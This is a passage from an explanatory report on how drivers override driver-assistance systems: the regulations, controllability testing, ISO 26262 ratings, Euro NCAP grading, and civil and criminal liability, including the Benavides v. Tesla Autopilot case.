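A manufacturer can't simply copy this exception into a driver-assistance system. Under Regulation No 157, the person may have been reading when the emergency began, so a sudden pull on the wheel is weak evidence of a considered decision. In assisted driving, the driver should already be watching and may have seen something the sensors missed. Regulation No 79 therefore keeps the 50-newton limit even for emergency steering.

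### Overriding a system that steers all the time

UN Regulation No 171 covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which keep a car in its lane and hold its speed for long periods. UNECE states in its introduction to the regulation that drivers remain responsible for controlling the vehicle and must permanently monitor their surroundings and the system.

The driver overrides the steering by turning the wheel and the speed by pressing the brake or accelerator. The designer must decide which functions stay on after each override. If touching the brake cancels speed control but leaves steering assistance on, the driver may think both are off. If steering round a pothole cancels all assistance, a driver who expects the car to steer through the next bend may drift out of the lane.

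A designer can treat a short steering input as a correction and a longer or stronger one as a request to take over. The car should signal any change with a sound, because the driver is looking at the road, not the dashboard. The system must not treat an override of one function as consent to another, such as by changing lanes when the driver accelerates to let someone merge behind.

### When the car starts the manoeuvre

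Until 2025, a DCAS could change lanes only if the driver started or confirmed the manoeuvre. An amendment that year allowed systems to start some manoeuvres themselves on motorways. The car may now start overtaking a truck without being asked, and the driver has to notice and intervene if it is a bad idea. By March 2026, Tesla already had similar technology in use in markets such as the United States, Canada, Japan and China, according to a Department for Transport review meant to help Britain decide on its own rules.

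The regulators' case depends on a driver who is awake, watching and able to override the system with the ordinary controls, so the system doesn't have to handle every situation alone. If a camera detects that the driver is looking away, the car gives a warning. Carmakers argue that system-initiated lane changes bring benefits, and the Department for Transport accepts that more proactive systems may reduce driver errors. For instance, a car that continuously monitors the lane behind could choose a safer gap than a driver who glances at the mirror once. Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their systems perform, which should reveal problems.

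Frank Mütze, an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council, argued against the change before governments adopted it. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) points out that people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and that a camera can check where drivers look but not whether they are thinking about the road. Some drivers see a hazard and still don't intervene because they believe the car will deal with it. The rules also let a driver look away for up to five seconds, which Mütze says is two and a half times what researchers consider safe.

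If a car moves smoothly across a 3.5-metre lane in five seconds, its side reaches the line after about 1.8 seconds. A driver who looks down just as the car begins to move sideways could miss the entire manoeuvre before the camera triggers a warning. The 50-newton limit on the force needed to override the steering is of little use to a driver who hasn't noticed the lane change. If the car announces the lane change five seconds beforehand, an attentive driver has nearly seven seconds to check the mirror and stop it before the car reaches the line.

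In a fatal crash at Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the area between a motorway and an exit. Mütze quotes American investigators' finding that the driver didn't respond, probably because of distraction by a phone game and too much trust in the system. Turning the wheel would have overridden Autopilot. The system had not initiated an overtake, so the crash isn't direct evidence about the new manoeuvres, but it shows that a driver may fail to use an easy override.

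Better technology may not solve this problem. Mütze describes research suggesting that Autopilot made mistakes often enough to keep Tesla drivers attentive. If that is right, drivers will be less attentive when a system that rarely makes mistakes does make one. He thinks a car that can choose its own lane changes should meet the standard for automated driving, with the manufacturer's system responsible instead of the driver.

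The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates the safeguards on such systems in America, also wants drivers to start or confirm every lane change. It told Mütze's organisation that nobody knows which safeguards would keep drivers sufficiently involved if they didn't have to do this. Of the first 14 systems it rated, 11 had poor safeguards overall. That result is evidence against the regulators' reliance on supervision, though the ratings covered far more than lane changes and the cars were built before the new European rules.

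There is still little evidence on whether supervising drivers can stop a bad manoeuvre in time. The Department for Transport warns against relying too much on studies of existing systems, because manoeuvres that the car starts make different demands on attention. This weakens both sides' evidence, but the burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove the driver's confirmation, since doing so would remove a safeguard mainly for convenience.

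*Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) compared asking for approval with allowing a veto, though in cars that drove themselves. In a simulator, 40 people approached slow traffic. One version of the system overtook only if the driver pressed a button to approve. Another overtook unless the driver pressed a button to refuse within six seconds. Drivers trusted and accepted the first version more than the second because they could check the next lane first. But they liked both less than two simpler versions that never changed lanes by themselves.

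The most important difference between the two versions is what the car does when a distracted driver doesn't respond. A car that needs approval to overtake stays behind the truck and arrives a little later, whereas a car that only warns the driver pulls out unsupervised. Requiring approval is safer in this case, but it isn't a perfect safeguard because drivers can get into the habit of pressing the button without looking.

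This reasoning applies to overtaking and other manoeuvres that can wait, but not to a car whose driver has fainted and can't give approval. Mütze makes the same exception for systems that steer an unresponsive driver's car to a safe stop. Such a system should start by itself but still yield to deliberate steering, in case the driver has only been slow to respond. A driver slumped over the wheel may also be turning it, so the system needs some other sign that the driver has recovered, such as open eyes or a pedal input that matches the steering.

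## Testing whether drivers can handle the intervention

Engineers can measure on a bench how hard a driver has to push to override a system, but they have to put ordinary drivers in the car to find out whether those drivers will push in time when the system makes a mistake. This kind of test measures controllability, the likelihood that ordinary drivers can avoid harm when a system acts wrongly or fails.

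### Running a test

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether drivers can cope when AEB brakes for nothing at 50 km/h.

The tester begins by choosing a fault that the system could produce. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study of two such faults, false braking and drifting into the oncoming lane on a bend. To make the drift realistic, the researchers drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla along a winding country road with steering assistance on, and used the recorded paths and warnings to program the simulator.

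The tester then recruits licensed drivers of different ages from outside the project and tells them the drive has another purpose, such as judging ride comfort. The drivers should first experience the system working properly, as its owners would. In the Michigan steering experiment, drivers experienced eight correct swerves before the false one.

The tester has to define a pass before anyone drives. In the earlier example of false braking at 50 km/h, the car one second behind avoided a collision only if the first driver overrode the braking within about 1.3 seconds. The test could therefore require the brakes to be released within that time. A driver who took two seconds to react would then fail, even if they said afterwards that they felt in control.

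Some test runs don't show whether a driver can handle a fault, for example if the driver was already braking for another reason when it began. VDA's *Safety requirements for Steer by Wire Steering Systems*, a study design from the German car industry, defines a valid data record and gives criteria for selecting participants. Without a definition fixed in advance, a tester could be tempted to discard failures as invalid.

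On a track, drivers feel the real deceleration. The tester can leave the road behind them empty and calculate whether a following car would have hit them. A simulator can safely include oncoming trucks, but it can't reproduce a second and a half of full braking, so it may miss cases where the braking throws a driver's foot onto the accelerator.

A test of how many drivers can handle an unexpected intervention should count only each driver's first one. *Investigating the feasibility of motorcycle autonomous emergency braking (MAEB)* describes a compromise for motorcycles, in which the brakes came on at unpredictable moments, about once every 100 seconds of riding, with only two or three repetitions of each condition. This design limits learning and allows comparisons between levels of braking. But after the first activation, riders know that the motorcycle may brake by itself, so later runs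 can't show how many riders would cope the first time.

### Why experts and forewarned drivers mislead

Suppose forewarned drivers take 0.8 seconds to press the accelerator and unprepared drivers take 1.5 seconds. If the limit is 1.3 seconds, only the forewarned drivers pass, although the car and the override are the same for both groups. Professional test drivers also have the advantage of knowing which input overrides the system.

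In the experiment described in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation silently steered towards a motorcycle on every automated drive. The researchers had told participants that the system "may falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions" and that they would need to intervene. They varied the motorcycle's position so that participants couldn't learn where the danger would come from, but participants still knew to expect it. Warning them is reasonable in a study of how people share control with automation, but it would make the proportion who avoided the motorcycle too favourable as evidence for approving a car.

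A driver who read the handbook eight months ago, if at all, is much less ready than a test participant who heard the warning ten minutes ago. The handbook's instruction to supervise the system is therefore not an equivalent warning, though a manufacturer might argue that it is.

Expert drivers are still useful for ruling out designs. If a test driver who knows what is coming can't override the braking in time, hardly anyone else can. Experts can also find the speed or bend at which a fault is hardest to handle, so that ordinary drivers are tested under those conditions.

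### Twenty passes out of twenty

European carmakers and their partners agreed on a procedure in RESPONSE 3, a research project co-funded by the European Commission. Manufacturers previously had no clear targets for how drivers should be able to interact with driver-assistance systems, according to the Dutch road safety institute's summary of the project. The project led to PReVENT's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), which is voluntary. It covers systems that sense the car's surroundings and actively support steering or speed control, and isn't specifically intended for anti-lock brakes or electronic stability control.

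The code accepts three kinds of final proof that drivers can control a system: the judgement of a panel of experts from several disciplines, a test with naive subjects, or a direct recommendation from the development team. Only the test produces new evidence about ordinary drivers. L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2021), a successor for automated driving, still has a section on controllability and "customer clinics", which is the industry's name for tests with ordinary drivers.

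The code gives the example of a test with 20 valid runs, all of which must be passes. If only 85% of drivers could handle the intervention, the chance of 20 passes in a row would be 0.85^20, or about 4%, so a tester who sees 20 passes can be fairly confident that more than 85% of drivers can handle it. But a system that one driver in ten can't handle would still pass about one test in eight.

| Share of drivers who can cope | Chance of 20 passes in 20 runs | Straight passes needed to show at least this share with 95% confidence |
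|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 19 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 82% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2,995 |

Each driver can be surprised only once, so 299 passes require 299 drivers. Few manufacturers will run such a test for every fault of every system, so a claim that 99% of drivers can cope usually depends partly on judgement.

The rule also fails many good designs. A system that 95% of drivers can handle fails nearly two times in three, so its manufacturer may want to repeat the test with another 20 people. But if a system that only 85% can handle gets five attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises from 4% to 18%. The manufacturer should therefore report every attempt. It could instead plan from the start to test 30 drivers and allow one failure. A system that only 85% can handle is about as unlikely to pass that test as a single 20-driver test, while a system that 95%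 can handle passes 55% of the time.

These calculations assume that the 20 people are a random sample of drivers. If they all work in the manufacturer's offices, the test provides little evidence about 80-year-old drivers.

### How controllability affects the required reliability

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, where drivers can generally control the situation, to C3, where this is difficult or impossible.

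Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's definition of C2, under which at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. The figure for C1 is 99%. The ratings for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. For hazards rated at least S1, E1 and C1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

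A fault in the electronics could make a car brake at full force on a motorway with traffic behind it. Engineers might rate severity at S3 and exposure at E4 whether or not the driver can override the braking.

| What the driver can do | Class | Level | Share of hardware faults that must not directly cause the hazard | Maximum rate of hardware failures that cause the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
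| Release the brakes in time, for at least 99% of drivers | C1 | B | 90% | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Release the brakes in time, for 90 to 99% | C2 | C | 97% | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Nothing, because there is no override | C3 | D | 99% | 1 in 100 million hours |

The figures for level B are recommendations, while those for C and D are requirements. Higher levels also require stricter methods for developing and checking the software. Removing a good override therefore raises the requirement by two levels. The electronics may then need a second, independent channel to confirm the command before the car brakes hard.

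A million cars that are each driven for 300 hours a year could have up to 30 such failures a year at level B or C, and up to three at level D. If 1% of drivers fail to cope, as in class C1, the 30 failures cause harm about once every three years. If 10% fail, as in class C2, they cause harm three times a year. The three failures at level D also cause harm three times a year if no driver can avoid it. At these maximum rates, the stricter electronics of level D make up for the loss of an override that lets 90% of drivers avoid harm, but not for the loss of one that lets 99% avoid it.

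An override doesn't automatically put the hazard in class C1, because drivers may be too slow to use it, and removing the override doesn't always lead to C3, because the driver behind may be able to stop. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence for the class it chooses. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a technical paper from the supplier Protean Electric, criticises the standard for giving examples of driving situations but being less clear about how to build that evidence. If all twenty drivers in a test pass, the result supports a claim that 85% of drivers can control the hazard. The RESPONSE 3 code considers this sufficient for C2, although the standard's own figure is 90%.

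*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the controllability classes assume an attentive driver. That assumption is doubtful for a system that steers for an hour at a time. A rating based on drivers who were doing their own steering shouldn't be applied to such a system without a new test.

The standard also covers only faults. If the electronics work perfectly but the software mistakes a shadow for a wall, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, applies instead. The manufacturer then has to reduce false detections, and building the hardware to level D won't help.

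### How Euro NCAP grades resistance at the wheel

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars star ratings for safety, publishes a separate grade for systems that steer and control speed together. *Safety Grading Scheme for Highway Assisted Driving Technology*, a paper by Tough, Grover and Avery of Thatcham Research, explains how the grading began. They found that the wheel's resistance was a key sign to drivers of what the system could do. In their first version of the test, the wheel was turned five degrees each way, and the score depended on how much extra torque this took with the assistance on.

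The current version of Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026) awards up to 25 of its 100 driver-engagement points for "driving collaboration". The car travels at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide with steering assistance on and the indicator off. In the pothole test, the steering wheel turns smoothly one way and then the other over four seconds, bringing the tyre to about 15 centimetres from the edge of the lane. In the partial lane change, the tyre goes about 50 centimetres over the line. The laboratory averages the peak torque over three runs and compares it with the torque when steering assistance is off.

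Five points depend on the torque, and the worse of the two tests counts:

| Torque with assistance on | Increase over assistance off | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 Nm | Any | 5 |
| More than 2.5 Nm | Up to 33% | 5 |
| More than 2.5 Nm | 33 to 67% | 3 |
| More than 2.5 Nm | 67 to 100% | 1 |
| More than 2.5 Nm | Over 100% | 0 |

A car that needs 2 Nm of steering torque without assistance and 3.2 Nm with it, a 60% increase, gets three points. A car with heavier steering that goes from 3 to 3.9 Nm, a 30% increase, gets all five. Tough and colleagues compared each car with itself so that manufacturers would remain free to choose heavy or light steering.

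The other 20 points depend on how the system responds when the driver overrides it, and a car can earn them only if the override torque is below 5 Nm. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, that is about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly half the legal limit. Steering assistance must continue throughout the pothole manoeuvre. It may pause during a partial lane change but must resume by itself once the car is back in its lane. In a full lane change it must give way, then resume in the new lane.

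The response matters more than the torque because it can determine whether a car scores in the driver monitoring part of the star rating. To score there, a car with assisted driving must get at least half the points for driving collaboration and at least half the points for driver monitoring. A car that earns the 20 response points but none for torque has 80% of the collaboration points, while a car with the lightest possible steering that fails on response has only 20%, below the required half.

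Euro NCAP also caps a system's assistance score at its driver engagement score. A system that earns 90 points for assistance but only 70 for driver engagement receives 70 for assistance. A car with no collaboration points can't get more than 75 for assistance.

For lane keeping, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2026) requires that the driver can override any intervention. To earn the points for driver acceptance, the torque needed to override must not exceed 3 Nm, plus a tolerance of 0.5 Nm. A system earns further points if it is easier to override, or doesn't intervene at all, when a camera shows that the driver is attentive and the steering suggests an intentional lane change. Full resistance returns when the driver looks away, and it remains at a road edge or when another vehicle is approaching in the next lane.

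A steering robot performs the lane-keeping torque measurements, so the grades show how much force an override takes and what the car does afterwards. They don't show how many drivers would override the system during a false swerve, because a robot can't be startled as a driver can. A manufacturer therefore still needs tests with unprepared people.

### Signs of a badly designed override

Once a prototype or a new model is on the road, four patterns suggest that the override needs work:

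| Sign | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Drivers override by accident | How often their ordinary pedal or steering force exceeds the override threshold when the system is off |
| Drivers fight the wheel | How long the driver's torque and the motor's torque oppose each other, per hour of driving |
| Drivers habitually switch the system off | The share of each driver's journeys on which it is off, from the car's records |
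| Drivers don't know that an override exists | The share of unprepared drivers who make no attempt to override a false intervention |

The threshold for telling accidental overrides from deliberate ones should be based on tests with many kinds of drivers and roads. A pedal force that drivers rarely reach on a smooth motorway may be common on a bumpy lane, where the foot bounces on the pedal.

The driver and the motor can apply opposing torques even when the system is working properly. A driver steering around roadworks, for example, may briefly steer against the motor and should be able to override it. If the opposition lasts several seconds, or recurs at the same bend, the system is either following the wrong path or yielding too slowly. Video of the road helps the designer tell which.

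Klingegård and Larsson surveyed 1,822 people online in 2021 to study how Swedish drivers used, or didn't use, six assistance systems. In a survey, drivers can give reasons that the car's records don't contain. The records need to distinguish between drivers, because if a system is off on 30% of journeys, three drivers in ten may never use it, or everyone may switch it off in city traffic. Only the first pattern suggests that some drivers have given up on the system.

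To find out whether drivers know about the override, a tester can combine the surprise test with an interview. The interview has to come second, because asking drivers how they would override the system tells them that they can. The recorded pedal and steering inputs show which drivers tried to override the system and failed, and which never tried. Those who never tried may have frozen, or may not have realised that the car was acting by itself. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, examines what causes such mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about what the system is doing, and how to measure it.

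## Working out who is responsible for the outcome

A driver who overrides a system, or fails to override it, may be civilly, criminally or morally responsible for a crash. Civil law determines who pays the injured person, and criminal law determines whether the state punishes anyone. Moral responsibility depends on who deserves blame, whatever a court decides. Civil, criminal and moral responsibility can differ for the same crash, because an owner may have to pay without having done anything wrong.

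People are at fault if they fail to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they have to pay damages even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect or, under a test many American courts use, less safe than a reasonable alternative design would have been.

### Germany and the United States

In Germany, the keeper of a car is the person who pays for its upkeep and controls its use, usually the owner. The keeper is strictly liable, up to a cap, for injuries the car's operation causes to others. Insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether the driver or the software was steering. The insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An American pedestrian usually has to prove that the driver was careless or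 that the car was defective, so who was in control becomes an issue much earlier.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Liable unless the driver can show they were not at fault | Liable if the victim proves carelessness |
| Keeper or owner | Strictly liable, up to a cap | Usually liable only for their own carelessness, but in Florida also for a careless borrower's |
| Manufacturer | Strictly liable for a defect | Strictly liable for a defect in most states, sometimes with punitive damages |
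| Several people responsible | The victim can claim the full sum from any of them | Varies by state, and in Florida each generally pays only its own share |
| Company as a criminal defendant | No, though authorities can fine it | Yes |

In Germany, the keeper's liability doesn't cover injuries to the person driving. A driver injured because their own car braked for no reason has to claim against the manufacturer and therefore prove a defect.

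European criminal law rests on individual guilt, as Gless and Ligeti (2023) explain in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, and several countries, including Germany, still reject the idea that a company can commit a crime. A German prosecutor therefore has to find a responsible person. This is often the driver, who must supervise an assisted car at all times, but it can also be a manager. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers who had failed to recall a leather spray after users reported lung damage. The criminal liability rules that France adopted in 2021 are for automated driving and don't release drivers of assisted cars from liability.

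*Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes two cases against drivers. In California, prosecutors charged Kevin George Aziz Riad, who allegedly had Tesla's Autopilot on when he ran a red light and killed two people in another car. In Germany, police followed a Tesla for fifteen minutes at about 110 km/h while its driver lay back with his eyes apparently closed. Nobody was hurt, but the police filed a complaint against him for endangering road traffic.

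### A false intervention that the driver could have overridden

On Thanksgiving Day in 2022, a Tesla on San Francisco's Bay Bridge suddenly changed lanes and stopped. The eight-car pile-up behind it injured nine people, including a two-year-old. According to Robertson, the driver blamed false braking by Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which the driver is supposed to supervise. If so, the driver could in principle have pressed the accelerator, but whether failing to do so was careless depends on how much time the driver had.

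Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h automatically brakes hard for a shadow, and the car behind hits it 1.2 seconds later. Few drivers react fast enough to prevent that. In the earlier example, intelligent speed assistance (ISA) misreads a sign and slows a car from 130 to 60 km/h. If a truck hits that car after 12 seconds, the car's driver had time to notice and press the accelerator harder, and failing to do so in fast traffic would count against them. The manufacturer would still bear some responsibility for the misread sign, though the available override may reduce its share.

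In Germany, the insurer of the car's keeper pays the injured in both examples, though the driver behind may share the cost if they were following too closely. An owner who ignored a recall letter about false braking would also be at fault. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone was personally careless, for example that the driver watched the car slow down for ten seconds and did nothing.

The recorded data must distinguish the driver's braking from the car's. If the brake pressure rises while the brake pedal is untouched, the system was braking. The accelerator position shows whether the driver tried to override the system, and camera images may show whether there was anything to brake for. But the basic American standard for crash recorders has long required only five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. A 0.3-second press on a pedal has a 40% chance of falling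 between two readings, so its absence from the record doesn't prove that the driver did nothing. A five-second record would also miss the first seven seconds of the ISA example.

### A false intervention that no driver input could defeat

If a car wrongly cancels the driver's steering and hits something the driver was trying to avoid, nobody can blame the driver for failing to override it. The driver may still be at fault for something earlier, such as speeding or driving for a week with a sensor warning lit. In Germany, the keeper's insurer again pays first and has a better claim against the manufacturer than in the previous case. Most of the moral responsibility lies with the people who decided that the driver should not be able to override the system, if they could have foreseen the error.

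Official approval only partly protects the manufacturer from liability. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer has a defence if the defect results from complying with a legal requirement. A truck maker could use this defence if a driver blamed the speed limiter for a crash, because the law rules out an override. A carmaker that removed an override could not use the defence if the law allowed the removal but did not require it. In Florida, a product that complies with a relevant government safety standard is presumed not to be defective, but the victim can rebut this presumption.

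Where courts compare the product with a reasonable alternative, the victim can point to an overridable version of the same system. The manufacturer can reply that the override would have let through more crashes than it prevented. Even if this is true, the crashes a system prevents are hard to show in a lawsuit. Suppose a non-overridable system prevents ten crashes and causes one, while an overridable system prevents six and causes none. The non-overridable system results in three fewer crashes, but its maker is the one who gets sued, because the victim of the crash it caused can sue, while the people it saved never find out. Fear of liability can therefore push a manufacturer to include an override even when it makes the car less safe overall.

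To determine who is responsible, investigators need a record of both the driver's inputs and the car's actions. The steering wheel angle alone could suggest that the driver steered clear of a hazard when the front wheels were actually pointing straight ahead. If the system was designed to yield to the driver and didn't, the manufacturer has a different problem, because the car didn't meet its own specification.

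### A correct intervention that the driver overrode

A driver who presses the accelerator to override intelligent speed assistance (ISA) outside a school and then hits a child is in the weakest legal position. The driver broke the speed limit, and the record of the pedal press makes it hard to claim that they hadn't noticed they were speeding. Criminal courts generally treat knowingly taking a risk as worse than overlooking it, so that record could lead to a more serious charge or a heavier sentence.

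The override may also have been a mistake. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious American transport accidents, reported on a Tesla that had crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The pedal data alone doesn't rule out that the driver was aiming for the brake. Better evidence includes how the press began, any attempt to steer away, and what the driver said straight afterwards, before learning what the data showed.

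The manufacturer has a good defence for providing an override that the rules require. Its choice of which driver input triggers the override is harder to defend, because the UN rules on automatic emergency braking (AEB) leave that choice open. If flooring the accelerator alone cancels the braking, a pedestrian hit by a confused driver could argue that the software should also have required some steering.

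An employer may be at fault if its drivers have to speed to keep to their schedule, or if it receives reports of frequent overrides and ignores them. Such an employer is also partly to blame morally, because it made the override likely.

### A missed intervention

When a system fails to act, the driver is in much the same position as the driver of an older car, who was always responsible for braking. A missed intervention isn't automatically a defect, since no automatic emergency braking (AEB) system intervenes every time it should. The court will consider what comparable cars could do and what the manufacturer led drivers to expect.

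Sometimes a seller creates the expectation that the car will brake by itself. Robertson cites a Texas lawsuit alleging that a salesperson told a customer to let automatic braking stop the car during a demonstration, and that the car did not stop. In a Florida suit, a dealership's employee allegedly drove into a tree while demonstrating the same kind of feature. An owner can also contribute to the outcome, for instance by failing to replace a cracked windscreen in front of the camera.

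The most useful record shows why the system didn't brake. The driver may have switched it off, the sensors may have missed the object, the software may have detected it but classified it as harmless, or an input from the driver may have suppressed the braking. Lawyers argued about this last possibility in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the most important American case so far on a driver who overrode part of an assistance system.

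### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, which it limited to 45 mph (72 km/h) on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph (100 km/h) while Autopilot continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign, went straight across a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

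The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the recorded data. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car showed McGee a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20% of the way down, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stays on at that level. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and didn't brake.

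McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at his speed. That gave him enough time to brake or override the steering. The two sides disagreed about what pressing the accelerator had changed.

| | Tesla | Benavides's estate and Angulo |
|---|---|---|
| What the accelerator did | It overrode cruise control, so the car would no longer brake automatically | It overrode only the 45 mph limit, and the safety features still worked |
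| Why the car didn't brake | Its emergency braking was for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one | The car had detected the danger and should have warned McGee or braked |
| Why McGee wasn't looking | He dropped his phone, as drivers of any car might | Autopilot had made him complacent |
| What Tesla should have done | Nothing more, because no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash | Blocked Autopilot on such roads and monitored drivers better |

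Tesla maintained that McGee had overridden Autopilot, so for the crash tests its expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo towards targets with their driver-assistance features off. The plaintiffs objected that Autopilot had been on during the crash. Judge Beth Bloom excluded the daytime tests at 25 mph as too different from the crash, but she allowed the night-time tests at about 60 mph and left the jury to decide how much of Autopilot had been working.

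Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own. A record of why the software did not brake might have settled this. The pedal data alone could not, because they showed what McGee had done but not everything the car had done in response.

Earlier records helped the plaintiffs more. In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive because he was inattentive. He often got round this by pulling over, shifting into park and starting again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on this road.

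Tesla asked the court to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone was responsible. McGee said he knew it was his job to drive safely but had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Judge Bloom found that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly given that expectation, as Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and misrepresentation but let the claims about design and warnings go to trial.

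In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to CBT News, Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums cover only Tesla's 33% share of the losses, which the jury valued at $70 million for Angulo. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

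Punitive damages are meant to punish, which makes them the part of a civil judgment closest to a criminal penalty. To award them, the jury in *Benavides* had to find gross negligence, defined in its instructions as conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for life or safety, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. The court gave weight to Tesla's repeated warnings and found no evidence that Tesla knew or should have known that the feature was likely to kill or badly injure someone, according to MTLR's *Driving Uncertainty*. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that this decision barred punitive damages in *Benavides*.

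Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, Benavides's estate and Angulo replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

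The verdict doesn't establish that a carmaker must brake for a driver who is pressing the accelerator. The jurors could have believed Tesla about the pedal and still held it liable for letting McGee use Autopilot on that road. The 33% of the fault they assigned to Tesla doesn't show which defect they based it on.

### What changes in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A car sold new in 2025 stays under the older directive of 1985, even if it crashes in 2030. Strict liability for defects remains, but five changes matter for interventions:

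- Software counts as a product, so its developer can be liable as well as the carmaker.
- A manufacturer that controls a car's software after the sale can be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply one that safety required.
- If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. This should help victims of a missed intervention by AEB, although a manufacturer will reply that AEB was never meant to prevent every crash.
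- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as braking logs, once the victim has made a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

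In a dispute like the one over McGee's accelerator, the last two changes would put pressure on the manufacturer to explain why its software didn't brake. A victim in Florida must prove a design defect with expert evidence.

The new directive keeps an older rule that a third party's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a German court found that a defect had contributed to a crash like McGee's, an injured pedestrian could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then seek a contribution from the driver. On the Florida jury's figures, the claim against the manufacturer would be about $129 million instead of $42.6 million. But German courts award much less for pain and suffering, and no punitive damages.

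### Should the driver answer for everything?

Many carmakers hold that a driver who must supervise the system is fully responsible for what it does. Robertson, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, thinks this misdescribes American law and is unfair. Manufacturers encourage drivers to trust the features, which can make drivers slower to take over when they have to. She argues that the law should place the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which is often partly the manufacturer. She therefore wants courts to treat the driver and the software as one system and divide liability between them. She also wants customers to sue over false claims about a car's abilities before anyone is hurt, so that manufacturers pay for exaggeration sooner.

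In *Benavides*, Tesla answered that manufacturers aren't responsible for protecting everyone from reckless drivers. Any safety feature may embolden a few drivers while protecting many more. If those few can sue, manufacturers may withhold the feature. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, adds that ordinary consumers would not expect a car to take back control while they were steering and accelerating. It also warns that braking for hazards outside the lane would have caused more false braking.

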